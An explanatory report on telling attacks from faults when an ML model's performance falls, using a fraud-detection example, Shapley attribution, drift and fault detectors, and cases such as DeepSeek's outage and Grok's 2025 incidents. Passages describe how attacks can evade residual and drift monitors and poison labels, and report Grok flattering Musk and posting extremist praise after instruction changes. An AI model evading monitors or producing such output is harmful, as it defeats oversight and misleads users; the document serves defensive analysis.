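The business change lowers performance by 3 points whether or not the fault or the attack is present. The fault alone lowers it by 3 points and the attack alone by 2, but together they lower it by 9. The extra 4 points are an interaction, a loss that occurs only when both causes are present. With the new market open and the feed down, the model missed 76 of the 100 campaign frauds, compared with about 33 that it would have missed if the feed had been working.

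The cost of the attack therefore depends on what has already gone wrong. Suppose the firm starts from a catch rate of 90% and adds the causes one at a time. If the attack comes first, it costs 2 points. If it comes last, it costs 12 − 6 = 6 points, the same as the estimate from the app channel. There are six possible orders. The attack adds 2 points in the three where it comes before the fault and 6 points in the three where it comes after, so the average is

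(2 + 2 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4 points

This average over all orders is the attack's Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

| Cause | Loss if it acts alone | Saving if the firm removes only this cause | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business change | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fault | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Attack | 2 | 6 | 4 |
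| Sum | 8 | 16 | 12 |

### Which figure to use

The attack's share of the fall is 17%, 50% or 33%, depending on the question. A security team that wants to know what the campaign would have done to a healthy system should use 2 points, or 17%. A manager who wants to know what stopping the campaign would have saved should use 6 points, or 50%, which is also the share the baseline gives. If an insurer covers attacks and a supplier has guaranteed the feed, they need shares that add up to the whole loss. The Shapley values do, and they assign 4 points, or 33%, to the attack.

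The points recovered by removing each cause separately add up to 16, more than the whole fall. This sum counts the 4 points of interaction twice, because either repairing the feed or stopping the campaign recovers them. A firm that repairs the feed first gains 7 points, then only 2 more by stopping the campaign.

Causes can also overlap, which has the opposite effect. Suppose an outage alone would lower performance by 5 points, a disguise alone would do the same, and both together would still lower it by only 5. Removing only one would not improve performance, so an investigator who tests each cause this way would find that neither matters. The Shapley value attributes 2.5 points of the fall to each.

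Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) list four conditions in *Why did the distribution change?* that only the Shapley value meets. The shares add up to the total loss. Two causes that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a cause that never adds anything gets none. If a loss is the sum of two smaller losses, each cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two. These conditions are sensible for accounting but have nothing to do with blame. The rule splits the 4 points of interaction equally between the criminals and the broken feed, whereas a court might well assign all 4 to the criminals.

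The result also depends on how the firm lists the causes. Suppose the feed carries two fields, and the outage helps the criminals only if both are missing. If the firm lists the loss of each field as a separate fault, the attack and the two faults split the interaction's 4 points three ways. The attack then gets 2 + 4/3 ≈ 3.3 points, and its share falls from 33% to 28%, although the events of the month are the same. The firm should settle the list before it calculates the shares.

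### Estimating the combinations nobody observed

The fraud firm can fill in its table by replay because it owns the model, has stored the inputs and already suspects three causes. Other investigators may have only two datasets, one from before the fall and one from after it. *Why did the Model Fail?*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, presents a way to estimate the missing combinations from those two datasets.

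The investigator first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables with arrows into x are its parents. The graph splits the probability of a whole record into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism. One might describe how many customers come from each market, and another how customers in a given market pay. The mechanisms are the players in Shapley's game. For any set S of them, the investigator imagines data in which the mechanisms in S have changed to their new form and the others have kept their old one. The value of the set is

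v(S) = average loss on the imagined data − average loss on the old data

where the loss might be 1 for each fraud missed and 0 for each fraud caught. The share of the fall assigned to a mechanism is the amount it adds to v, averaged over all orders.

Nobody has a sample of the imagined data, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old records to resemble it. Suppose the fraud model catches 72% of large frauds and 92% of the rest, and large frauds have risen from 10% to 20% of all frauds. Each old record of a large fraud gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and every other fraud record gets 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89. The reweighted catch rate is 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 92 = 88%, down from 90%, so changing this mechanism alone lowers the rate by 2 points. If several mechanisms change, the investigator multiplies their weights.

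With many variables, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones can estimate the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, it should give a large fraud a 2/3 probability of being new. Those odds are 2 to 1, so the weight is 2. For a variable with parents, a second classifier is trained on the parents alone, and the weight is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's.

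Reweighting fails if the old data contain no examples of what came later. The fraud firm had no customers in the new market before that market opened, and no weight can turn zero records into 30% of the total. A disguise that nobody had tried before causes the same problem. The firm could instead reweight the latest week to resemble the earlier period. That would work for the change in market, because the latest week still includes payments from customers in the old market, but not for the feed, because the latest week lacks the feed's real values.

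The method also assumes that the investigator knows the graph, that the data include every relevant variable, and that each mechanism can change without the others. Data alone usually can't supply the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe two systems in which a model's loss rises by exactly the same amount. The correct attribution is to x in the system where x causes y, and to y in the system where y causes x.

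### How well the method worked

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on shifts they had created. In an artificial dataset with five mechanisms, it assigned the change in accuracy to the right ones. With a wrong graph, it gave noisy or misleading results.

A test with coloured images of handwritten digits shows why the attribution has to take the model into account. When the link between colour and label changed, the method attributed the fall in accuracy of an ordinary model, which had learned to rely on colour, to that change. For a second model that had learned to ignore colour, the method attributed almost none of the errors to the same change.

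In a third test, the researchers generated pictures of faces and changed between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often men and women wear lipstick. They then checked whether the mechanisms with the largest attributions were the ones they had changed. The method scored 100% with one change, 72% with two, and between 85% and 93% with three to six. The scores for three to six changes are less impressive because guessing works better when more mechanisms have changed. With six changes, picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would find about two-thirds of the changed ones. But some of the changes hardly affected the model, so small attributions for them were correct.

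The most realistic test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and tested it on patients from four hospitals in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South. Using only 250 Southern patients, the method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the finding about age, but the two percentages measure different things. The first is a share of the original model's increase in error, and the second compares that model with the retrained one. Nobody knows the correct shares for the other mechanisms.

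A fifth test used tissue images from five hospitals, where models trained at one hospital often did worse at another. The method attributed most of the fall to differences in the images and little to differences in the relation between image and diagnosis. Earlier studies had improved such models by adapting them to new images, which is consistent with this result.

Small samples make these estimates unreliable. In an artificial example, the correct attribution to one mechanism was about 0.17. For the kind of classifier the researchers mainly used, the typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 records and about 0.04 with 50,000. The fraud firm has 1,000 web frauds a week, so it should trust its replays more than an estimate of this kind.

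### Methods that divide the fall differently

Zhang and colleagues built on work by Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, who wanted to explain why a distribution had changed, for example why a retailer's stock had fallen. In American census records from 1994, the Amazon method traced the income gap between men and women mainly to differences in occupation among people with the same education. The method doesn't take a predictive model into account, so it would assign a large share to a large change in a field that the fraud model ignores, even though that change had cost the firm nothing.

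Budhathoki and colleagues also leave attacks out of their method. They consider only changes that replace one mechanism and leave the others alone, and point out that adversarial perturbation can change the data arbitrarily. A criminal who alters a payment's size, timing and address together, so that the combination looks honest, need not follow the dependencies in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues also assume independent mechanisms, so their method has the same difficulty.

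An investigator without a causal graph can use the method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It constructs a shared distribution, made up of the kinds of input that are common in both periods, and splits the increase in loss into three terms:

increase = (L_old,shared − L_old) + (L_new,shared − L_old,shared) + (L_new − L_new,shared)

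L_old and L_new are the average losses in the two periods, and "shared" marks a period's average after reweighting to the shared distribution. The first term is the loss from seeing more of the hard but familiar inputs. The second is the loss from a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The third is the loss from inputs that used to be rare or absent. Because it includes this third term, the method can handle a new market, which reweighting alone cannot.

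Cai and colleagues trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to the two changes in inputs. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland are on average better educated. Once they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, the model reached 70% in Maryland. A change in something the firm doesn't record can therefore look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If criminals began to exploit a detail of the checkout that the model never sees, the firm could mistake the attack for a new pattern of honest behaviour.

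Cai and colleagues' method also follows one fixed order. It measures the first change in inputs under the old relation and the second under the new one, so it doesn't average out interactions as a Shapley value does. For the fraud firm, the bigger problem is that the third term would contain both the new market's payments and any disguise nobody had used before. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) breaks the terms down further and estimates how much each variable contributes, again without a causal graph.

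### Newer methods

Most of the later work keeps Shapley's averaging and changes what receives a share. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies it to a single case, such as one customer whose result has changed. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) gives another way to estimate the combinations that requires only the causal order of the variables. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to models that outline damaged tissue on brain scans, and separates the effect of a different scanner from the effect of radiologists marking the tissue differently. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions through subgroups of the data. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) starts from the method of Budhathoki and colleagues and also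 describes the need to average over orders.

The newest work is closest to the fraud firm's problem, because it separates changes in customers from faults in the software that prepares the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues tried to estimate the performance of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They compared the estimates with the model's true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. In one scenario customers listened less, and in another a join, which combines two tables, failed and replaced half of the activity records with zeros.

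| What had changed | Error if the estimate assumes no change | Error if it assumes a change in customers | Error if it assumes a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both things had changed, assuming a change in either one alone gave a worse estimate than assuming no change.

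Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old data with known labels. They copy the fault into the old records and reweight them to match the new customers, using only fields that the fault didn't affect. Across twelve public datasets with missing-data faults, their method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the usual reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

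They also estimate the "repair gain", the improvement from fixing one fault while everything else stays the same. For the fraud firm, this is the 7 points it would gain by repairing the feed. In every combination of dataset, type of fault and measure they report, the estimate was more accurate when it allowed for the change in customers. In a simulated twelve-week example, correcting an error in currency units was the most valuable repair in week 9, but it appeared slightly harmful in a test that ignored the new mix of customers. In week 12, refreshing an outdated table lowered the F1 score.

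These results come from tests on real datasets to which the researchers added faults. In most tests, they gave the method information about those faults, and none of the tests included an attack. The method also needs records of how the software produced each value, such as whether a join succeeded.

### From changed inputs to an attacker

All these methods assign a fall to a part of the process that produces the data, but none can show whether anyone intended it. Suppose the fraud firm had never heard of the campaign, and one of the methods correctly found that a change in the features of frauds accounted for 4 points of the fall. The method would give the same answer if thieves had moved to hijacked accounts for reasons unrelated to the model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest et al.) adds a map of the software, which can show whether a shift arose inside the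 data pipeline or before the data reached it. A shift from outside could still be a business change, natural drift or an attack.

To get from "the inputs changed" to "an attacker changed them", investigators need evidence about how people behaved.

| Part that changed | Possible cause without an attacker | Possible attack | Evidence that would point to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the frauds | Thieves switch to hijacked accounts | Criminals disguise payments to get past the model | Linked accounts try small variations until one works, then repeat it |
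| Mix of customers | A new market opens | Criminals register fake customers | New accounts share devices and fail identity checks |
| Relation between features and labels | A refund policy changes what counts as fraud | Someone submits false labels | Reviewers overturn labels from one source, whose owner profits from the errors |
| Values from the feed | A scheduled job fails | Someone cuts off or alters the feed | Logs trace the failure to an account that the criminals controlled |

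This evidence has to connect to individual records, because an attack may explain only part of a change. Suppose another retailer finds that restoring last month's pattern to all its frauds would recover 6 points. It can link some of those frauds to a series of trial payments, and restoring the pattern to only the linked frauds recovers 4 points. The retailer has good reason to blame an attack for those 4 points. The other 2 could come from natural drift or from attack payments it failed to link.

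Evidence about what people did or knew can also change each cause's share of the fall. The table of combinations assumes that the firm could remove the fault and the attack independently. If the logs show that the criminals brought the feed down, the outage counts as part of the attack, which then accounts for 12 − 3 = 9 points, or 75% of the fall. If the feed failed by accident and the criminals came because they noticed, preventing the outage would also have prevented the campaign, and so the same 9 points of the fall, while stopping the campaign alone would still have prevented only 6. The catch rates are identical in both cases, so the firm has to find out who knew about the outage and when.

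## When an attack cannot be told from a fault

Suppose the fraud firm's feed failed because a scheduled job stopped running. The job may have crashed, or an insider may have stopped it. Either way, the model received the same zeros for the same payments and missed the same frauds, so the firm can't tell which happened from the payment data, however much of it they examine.

If an attack and a fault produce the same observations with the same probabilities, every likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the prior odds stay the same however many observations there are. Even weak evidence would be better, because it accumulates. Fifty independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 each multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

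Statisticians call two such explanations observationally equivalent. The equivalence holds only for a particular set of records, and a different kind of record may distinguish them. Suppose that somebody logged in to the feed's server shortly before 80% of deliberate stoppages but only 4% of crashes. Such a login is 20 times as likely before a deliberate stoppage as before a crash, so finding one raises the probability of a deliberate stoppage from 5% to about 51%.

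The firm can still measure the damage, because repairing the feed in a replay recovers 7 points in either case.

### Attacks that a fault detector misses

Control engineers have worked out this limit mathematically. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, describe a power network by its internal state x, its measurements y and a term u for any disturbance. A failed sensor and a falsified measurement enter their equations as the same term, because the equations describe what changed and have no place for anyone's intention. They define an attack as undetectable if, at every time t when the operator checks,

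y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

The left side is what the operator measures when the network starts in state x₁ and someone disturbs it. The right side is what the operator would measure if the network started in state x₂ and nobody disturbed it. If the two are equal, the measurements look like normal operation.

Sometimes the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which components are affected. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack unidentifiable if interference with a different set of components, no larger than the set actually attacked, could have produced the same measurements.

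Better observations can remove the problem. A detector that checks each moment separately misses some attacks that it would catch if it also checked how the readings change over time. In a standard test network with 14 junctions, a detector that made both checks needed only one exact measurement of the voltage angle at a junction to catch every attack on the measurements. This result assumes no noise.

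Most fault detectors work alongside the controller, the software that sends commands to machinery and receives measurements back. They predict each measurement from the commands and calculate

residual = measurement received − measurement predicted

A broken part usually makes the residual large. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that some attacks leave the residual unchanged, and that little research had tried to separate faults from attacks by their structure. A later paper, *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026), argues that faults and attacks act on different parts of the combined record of commands and measurements, but that the usual view of a control system mixes their effects.

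*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second detector beside the machinery. The detector predicts each command from the real measurements and compares the prediction with the command that arrives. The command still fits the prediction when a part breaks, because the controller responds correctly to the abnormal readings, but not when someone alters the data in transit.

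| Detector beside the controller | Detector beside the machinery | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Neither |
| Alarm | Normal | Fault |
| Normal | Alarm | Attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and attack |

In a drone simulation, the detectors responded as the table predicts except when an attack replaced current measurements with old ones while a part was failing. In that case, only the detector beside the machinery responded, so a diagnosis of "attack" may miss a fault.

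The table also depends on where faults and attacks occur. Xue and colleagues assume that faults arise in the machinery and that attackers alter data on the network without disturbing the usual residual. A damaged cable that garbles the commands would probably set off both detectors and be mistaken for an attack, while a sensor that a saboteur broke by hand would look like a fault. The two detectors are still useful because they narrow down where the problem arose, and so which logs to read. The fraud firm can do something similar by asking the feed's supplier for its record of what it sent.

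### Changes that a drift monitor misses

Most drift detectors compare a recent window of data with an earlier one. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that such a detector, whatever statistical test it uses, misses any drift that leaves the average mix of data the same in both windows of every pair it compares.

It can be useful for a detector to miss a drift that is harmless. Shopping differs between weekdays and weekends, but every full week contains the same number of each, so a detector that compares whole weeks ignores the cycle. When Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. But a detector designed to ignore one harmless pattern will also ignore other changes that average out over the same windows. Using detectors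 with different windows reduces this risk, because a drift then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

Other monitors track the error rate. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) notes that several common ones assume drift will change a model's accuracy. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail in both directions. A fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same. The best model can also change while the fixed model's error stays level, so a level error rate is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the fraud firm gets more payments of a kind that no model handles well, its catch rate will fall and retraining won't help. If thieves replace one kind of fraud with another that the model catches equally often, the catch rate will stay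 level, although a retrained model might now do better.

Attacks are also hard to identify in models that learn continuously from new records, because poisoning can coincide with genuine drift, as Korycki and Krawczyk warned. Suppose the share of gift-card payments labelled as fraud rises from 10% to 30%. Fraud may have increased, somebody may be submitting false labels, or both, and the labels fit all three explanations. If independent reviewers check a random sample of the payments and find that 20% are fraudulent, false labels account for half of the rise, but the check does not show whether anyone meant to deceive the model.

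### What the unexplained remainder contains

Investigators who can't observe an attack's effect directly may try to find it by subtraction. The fraud firm lost 12 points. The new market explains 3 of them and the feed, acting without the campaign, explains another 3, which leaves 6. The replay and the comparison with the app also put the campaign's cost at 6 points, so in this case the subtraction gives the right answer. Without those checks, all the firm would know is that

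remainder = attack + unlisted causes + errors in the other estimates + chance

A remainder of 6 points could consist of 2 from the attack, 2 from an unnoticed checkout bug, 1 from the firm underestimating the outage's effect, and 1 from chance.

Errors and chance alone make the remainder quite uncertain. The standard error is about 0.95 points for the earlier catch rate, 1.3 for the latest one and 0.7 for the cost of the new market. If it is 1.2 for the cost of the outage, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is

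√(0.95² + 1.3² + 0.7² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95% interval then runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, before any allowance for unlisted causes.

The remainder also depends on how the firm measured the known causes. If its engineers measure the outage by repairing the feed while the campaign is still running, they will find that the outage lowered performance by 7 points instead of 3. The remainder then drops to 2, although the attack is the same. An unlisted cause that improved performance would also reduce the remainder, possibly to zero.

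The firm can repeat the subtraction for earlier months in which a careful review found no attack, to see how much it normally leaves unexplained. If those months often have remainders of 3 or 4 points, a remainder of 6 is not very surprising.

### How large an unlisted cause would have to be

The comparison with the app has a similar weakness. Suppose an unlisted cause lowered performance by u points on the web channel only. The attack then lowered it by 6 − u points. Nobody knows u, but the firm can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If u is 3, the attack had half the effect it seemed to have, and if u is 6, it had none.

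The firm can judge whether such values are plausible from how much the gap between the channels has changed before. Suppose it compares 12 pairs of ordinary weeks from the past year, with the two weeks in each pair a month apart, and finds that the gap never changed by more than 3 points without a known cause. If an unlisted cause had an effect of 3 points, the attack would still account for the other 3 of the 6 points. An unlisted cause would need twice that effect to account for all 6.

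Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this idea into a formal method. They start from the equation

estimated effect = true effect + difference in trends

where the difference in trends is how far the two groups would have moved apart anyway. The usual difference-in-differences estimate assumes that this is zero. Rambachan and Roth instead let it be as large as M times the largest earlier difference between one period and the next. With a single later period, the true effect then lies between

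estimate − M × largest past gap and estimate + M × largest past gap

which is how Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, writes the range. The fraud firm's estimate is 6 points and its largest past gap is 3.

| M | Largest unlisted effect allowed, in either direction | Cost of the attack | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 6 points | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 4.5 to 7.5 points | 38% to 63% |
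| 1 | 3 points | 3 to 9 points | 25% to 75% |
| 2 | 6 points | 0 to 12 points | 0% to 100% |

Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the event as after it. The fraud firm has 12 earlier comparisons and only one later one, which makes M = 1 a more cautious choice, since the largest of 12 differences tends to be well above a typical one. But this month was unusual compared with the earlier weeks, because the firm had just entered a new market. It may also have made other changes to its website, so an unlisted cause could have had a larger effect than anything in the past year.

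The table leaves out sampling error, which the full method includes. As a rough check, the firm can start from the lower end of its 95% interval, 1.7 points, instead of 6. An unlisted cause that accounted for 1.7 points, or about 0.6 times the largest past gap, would bring that lower limit to zero.

The breakdown value is the largest M at which the interval still excludes zero. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting each day. These results are fragile, because a divergence just over half as large as one that had already occurred would put both in doubt.

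Chance also affects the past gaps. With 1,000 frauds in each group, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance alone may explain why the largest of 12 changes was 3 points. Averaging over several weeks would give a steadier benchmark, but the firm would also have to average over equally long periods when estimating the attack's effect.

The firm can also use what it knows about the likely unlisted causes. If the only plausible one is a checkout bug, which could lower the web catch rate but not raise it, the range at M = 1 narrows to between 3 and 6 points. If the web channel had been steadily losing half a point a month relative to the app, the firm should expect that to continue and reduce the estimate to 5.5 points. Rambachan and Roth's version for such cases limits how sharply the trend can change. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026),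 a study of Wikipedia, based its limit on the largest past gap instead, because the earlier differences fluctuated around zero with no steady trend.

Leavitt objects that the method can make a result look robust when the comparison group has departed from its past. The fraud firm's app had been steady at 90% and then fell to 84%. If the firm predicted the web channel's performance from that channel's own steady past, it would attribute all 12 points of the fall to the attack, not 6. Leavitt uses the difference between such predictions, here 6 points, in place of the largest past gap. At M = 1 the range is then 0 to 12 points, so the comparison can't show whether the attack caused any of the fall.

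The objection is strongest when nobody knows why the comparison group changed. The fraud firm knows that the feed and the new market affected both channels, so it has good reason to reject a prediction that ignores them. An investigator who can't explain the app's fall should use the wider range.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) suggests reporting how large a later difference in trends one would have to allow for before the effect was no longer statistically significant. The fraud firm could report that the campaign lowered its catch rate unless something else affected the website by more than about 0.6 times the largest past gap. A manager who remembers a botched checkout update that week can then judge whether the update is likely to have had an effect that large.

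### Accuracy without real attacks

Software that classifies incidents as attacks or faults needs examples of both, but confirmed attacks are scarce, so researchers tend to make their own examples. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers, Ahsan and colleagues wrote five incidents by hand, and Xue and colleagues tested their detectors on computer models.

A classifier trained on simulated attacks may learn to recognise quirks of the simulation. If a script starts every attack exactly on the hour, the classifier can score well from the timestamps alone. Testing it on more attacks from the same script won't expose the mistake. A fairer test would use attacks that another team designed, including a type absent from the training data, and would simulate the faults in the same way as the attacks.

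Equivalent cases also limit how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose 30% of attacks and 30% of faults leave identical records. In a test with equal numbers of each, even the best possible classifier can only guess in those cases, so it will be right 70% + 15% = 85% of the time. If someone reports 95% on such data, the classifier is probably relying on differences in how the researchers prepared the examples.

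Even a correctly measured accuracy of 95% can mislead, because tests often contain as many attacks as faults and real incident records don't. If attacks contribute to 5% of falls in performance, a classifier that correctly identifies 95% of attacks and 95% of faults will still raise false alarms half the time it reports an attack. If real attacks differ from the simulated ones and the classifier catches only 60% of them, about 61% of its alarms will be false.

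A few real cases can't show that a classifier detects attacks reliably. A classifier that detects only 55% of attacks has about a 5% chance of detecting five out of five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90%, it would have to detect 29 out of 29. The labels on real cases may also be wrong. If investigators decided that an incident was an attack because of its traffic pattern, a classifier that uses the same pattern will match their label whether or not they were right.

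### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Some causes can't be told apart only because nobody kept the records that would distinguish them, and the firm usually can't create those records afterwards. To replay past decisions, it needs each payment's raw data, the values the model received, the model's version and the model's decision. Because cardholders may dispute a payment weeks later, the firm should keep these records for every payment until the deadline for disputes has passed. After that, it can keep the records for all frauds and a random sample of the rest, provided it notes what fraction it sampled.

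The firm also needs dated versions of its data and models. Many firms overwrite a customer's history every night, so a month later nobody can tell what the history contained when the model scored a payment. The firm should save a copy of each model's training data, code and settings, and label each training record with its source and date. Otherwise, it can't retrain a model with a suspect source removed, or compare old and new models to rule out poisoning.

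Logs need protection from an intruder who wants to change them. One method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. If the firm sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, an intruder can't rewrite the earlier entries without being detected. This method doesn't prevent someone from writing a false entry in the first place. It also can't recover events that nobody logged, so the firm should log who starts and stops the feed's jobs as well as what the model decides.

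The comparison group has to be stable as well. The app is a useful comparison only if the firm records every difference in how it treats the app and the website, such as software releases that reach the website first. If the firm also runs a fixed set of payments with known answers through the live system every day, it can tell when the system itself changed.

Some firms also keep an older model running on a small random share of traffic. If that share included 5% of the web frauds, or 50 a week, the older model's catch rate would have a standard error of about 4 points, too large to detect a 6-point difference in one week. This traffic also can't replace unexposed traffic, because the campaign would reach it too.

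The firm can test its records by using them to reproduce the catch rate from an ordinary past week. If the rate was originally 90% but comes out at 86%, something is missing from the records, and a replay of the attack could also be wrong by four points.

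## Judging a claim that an attack was to blame

Most customers, insurers, journalists and regulators who hear that an attack damaged an AI system never see its logs. They have the operator's statement and perhaps some behaviour they can test themselves. The operator usually has a stake in the answer, so it helps to work out who would gain from each possible explanation before weighing the evidence.

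### Who gains from each answer

An operator may prefer to blame an attacker, because it would rather look like a victim than admit to a careless release. A contract may also excuse a supplier for failures that outsiders caused, and an insurance policy may cover attacks but not the firm's own mistakes. Other operators have an incentive to hide an attack, because admitting a breach can bring lawsuits and drive away customers who would have forgiven a bug.

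People with money at stake can distort a finding even if every figure in it is true. Suppose each missed fraud costs the fraud firm $200, its insurer covers attacks, and its supplier has guaranteed the feed. One percentage point is ten web frauds a week, or $2,000. The firm can truthfully tell the insurer that stopping the campaign would have saved 6 points, or $12,000 a week, and tell the supplier that a working feed would have saved 7 points, or $14,000. The two claims add up to $26,000, but the total loss from the campaign and the outage was only 9 points, or $18,000. The insurer would rather use the loss that the campaign would have caused on its own, which is 2 points, or $4,000.

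An interested party may be right, but its word is weaker evidence. Suppose operators blame an attack in 90% of the cases where there was one. If they also blame an attack in 30% of other cases, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a prior of 5% to only 14%. If they do so in 2% of other cases, the ratio is 45 and the probability rises to 70%. Nobody seems to know the real rates, but a reader can guess which case is closer to the truth from what the operator stood to gain. An operator that blames itself, as Anthropic did in its postmortems, is usually easier to believe.

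### DeepSeek's overloaded service

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said large-scale malicious attacks had forced it to limit new registrations. The security news site The Record reported that DeepSeek's assistant had just replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store after a surge in interest over the weekend. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Magazine UK that DeepSeek might have lacked the capacity for its legitimate traffic and presented the outage as a cyberattack. He expected a formal investigation report to clarify what had happened.

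DeepSeek's response fits both explanations. Limiting registrations while letting existing users log in relieves a crowded service and also stops attackers from opening fake accounts. TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reports that DeepSeek applied a fix but registration trouble continued the next day, and that status updates described the problem as "degraded performance". A careful operator would use that neutral label while looking for the cause, but an operator with no evidence of an attack would use it too. DeepSeek had not disclosed the exact form of the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025), and it didn't answer The Record's questions about the source.

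Both explanations may also be true, because sudden fame attracts attackers as well as customers. Suppose a service can handle 100,000 requests a minute and receives 120,000 from customers and 80,000 from attackers. If it drops requests at random, half of them fail, including 60,000 from customers. Without the attack, the service would still have been overloaded and 20,000 customer requests would have failed, so the attack caused two-thirds of the customer failures.

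To make this calculation, an outsider needs to know the service's capacity and how many requests came from each group. An operator can publish these totals without identifying any customer. The operator should also explain how it told the groups apart, because a new customer who keeps pressing "retry" can look a lot like an automated attack.

### Four explanations for Grok's behaviour

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, misbehaved publicly at least four times in 2025. Each time, xAI or Musk gave a cause.

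| Incident | Stated cause | Evidence the company gave | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation | An employee changed Grok's instructions without approval | A cofounder's account | The changed instruction and its effect, but not who approved it |
| May: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorised change to the instructions | A company statement | The posts, but not the internal change log |
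| July: Grok posted praise of Hitler | An update that let in an outdated instruction | The wording it blamed | The posts, and the later versions of the instructions |
| November: Grok ranked Musk above almost everyone | Adversarial prompting by users | Musk's statement | Whether ordinary questions got the same answers |

X users found the February change to Grok themselves, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change through without approval. The lack of approval doesn't make the change an attack, since the employee may have mistakenly thought xAI would welcome an instruction that shielded its owner. Platformer quotes the company as saying that the employee had not fully absorbed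 its culture, which sounds more like bad judgement than sabotage. An outsider would need the change log and the employee's own account to decide whether it was an attack.

The May explanation has the same gap. Both explanations also omit why one person could change the answers that millions of people received. If a routine review would have stopped the change, the lack of one was also a cause.

Outsiders had more information in July, because xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to The Decoder, xAI said an outdated instruction had made Grok copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The company temporarily took Grok offline and removed the instructions it blamed. This explanation is fairly credible, because xAI was blaming its own update.

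Outsiders suspected a cause before xAI explained the posts. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. But The Decoder found that Grok was still instructed to assume media bias after the instructions were corrected. If xAI diagnosed the problem correctly, users had noticed a real change, but it was not enough to cause the worst posts.

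A company's published instructions may also differ from the ones it is running. Outsiders can test this by asking the system the same questions before and after a published change. For example, Willison (2025) recorded a July change meant to stop Grok from searching the web for its identity and concluding that its surname was Hitler. If Grok's answer about its surname changes when the published instructions do, they probably match the ones in use.

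### Did ordinary questions flatter Musk too?

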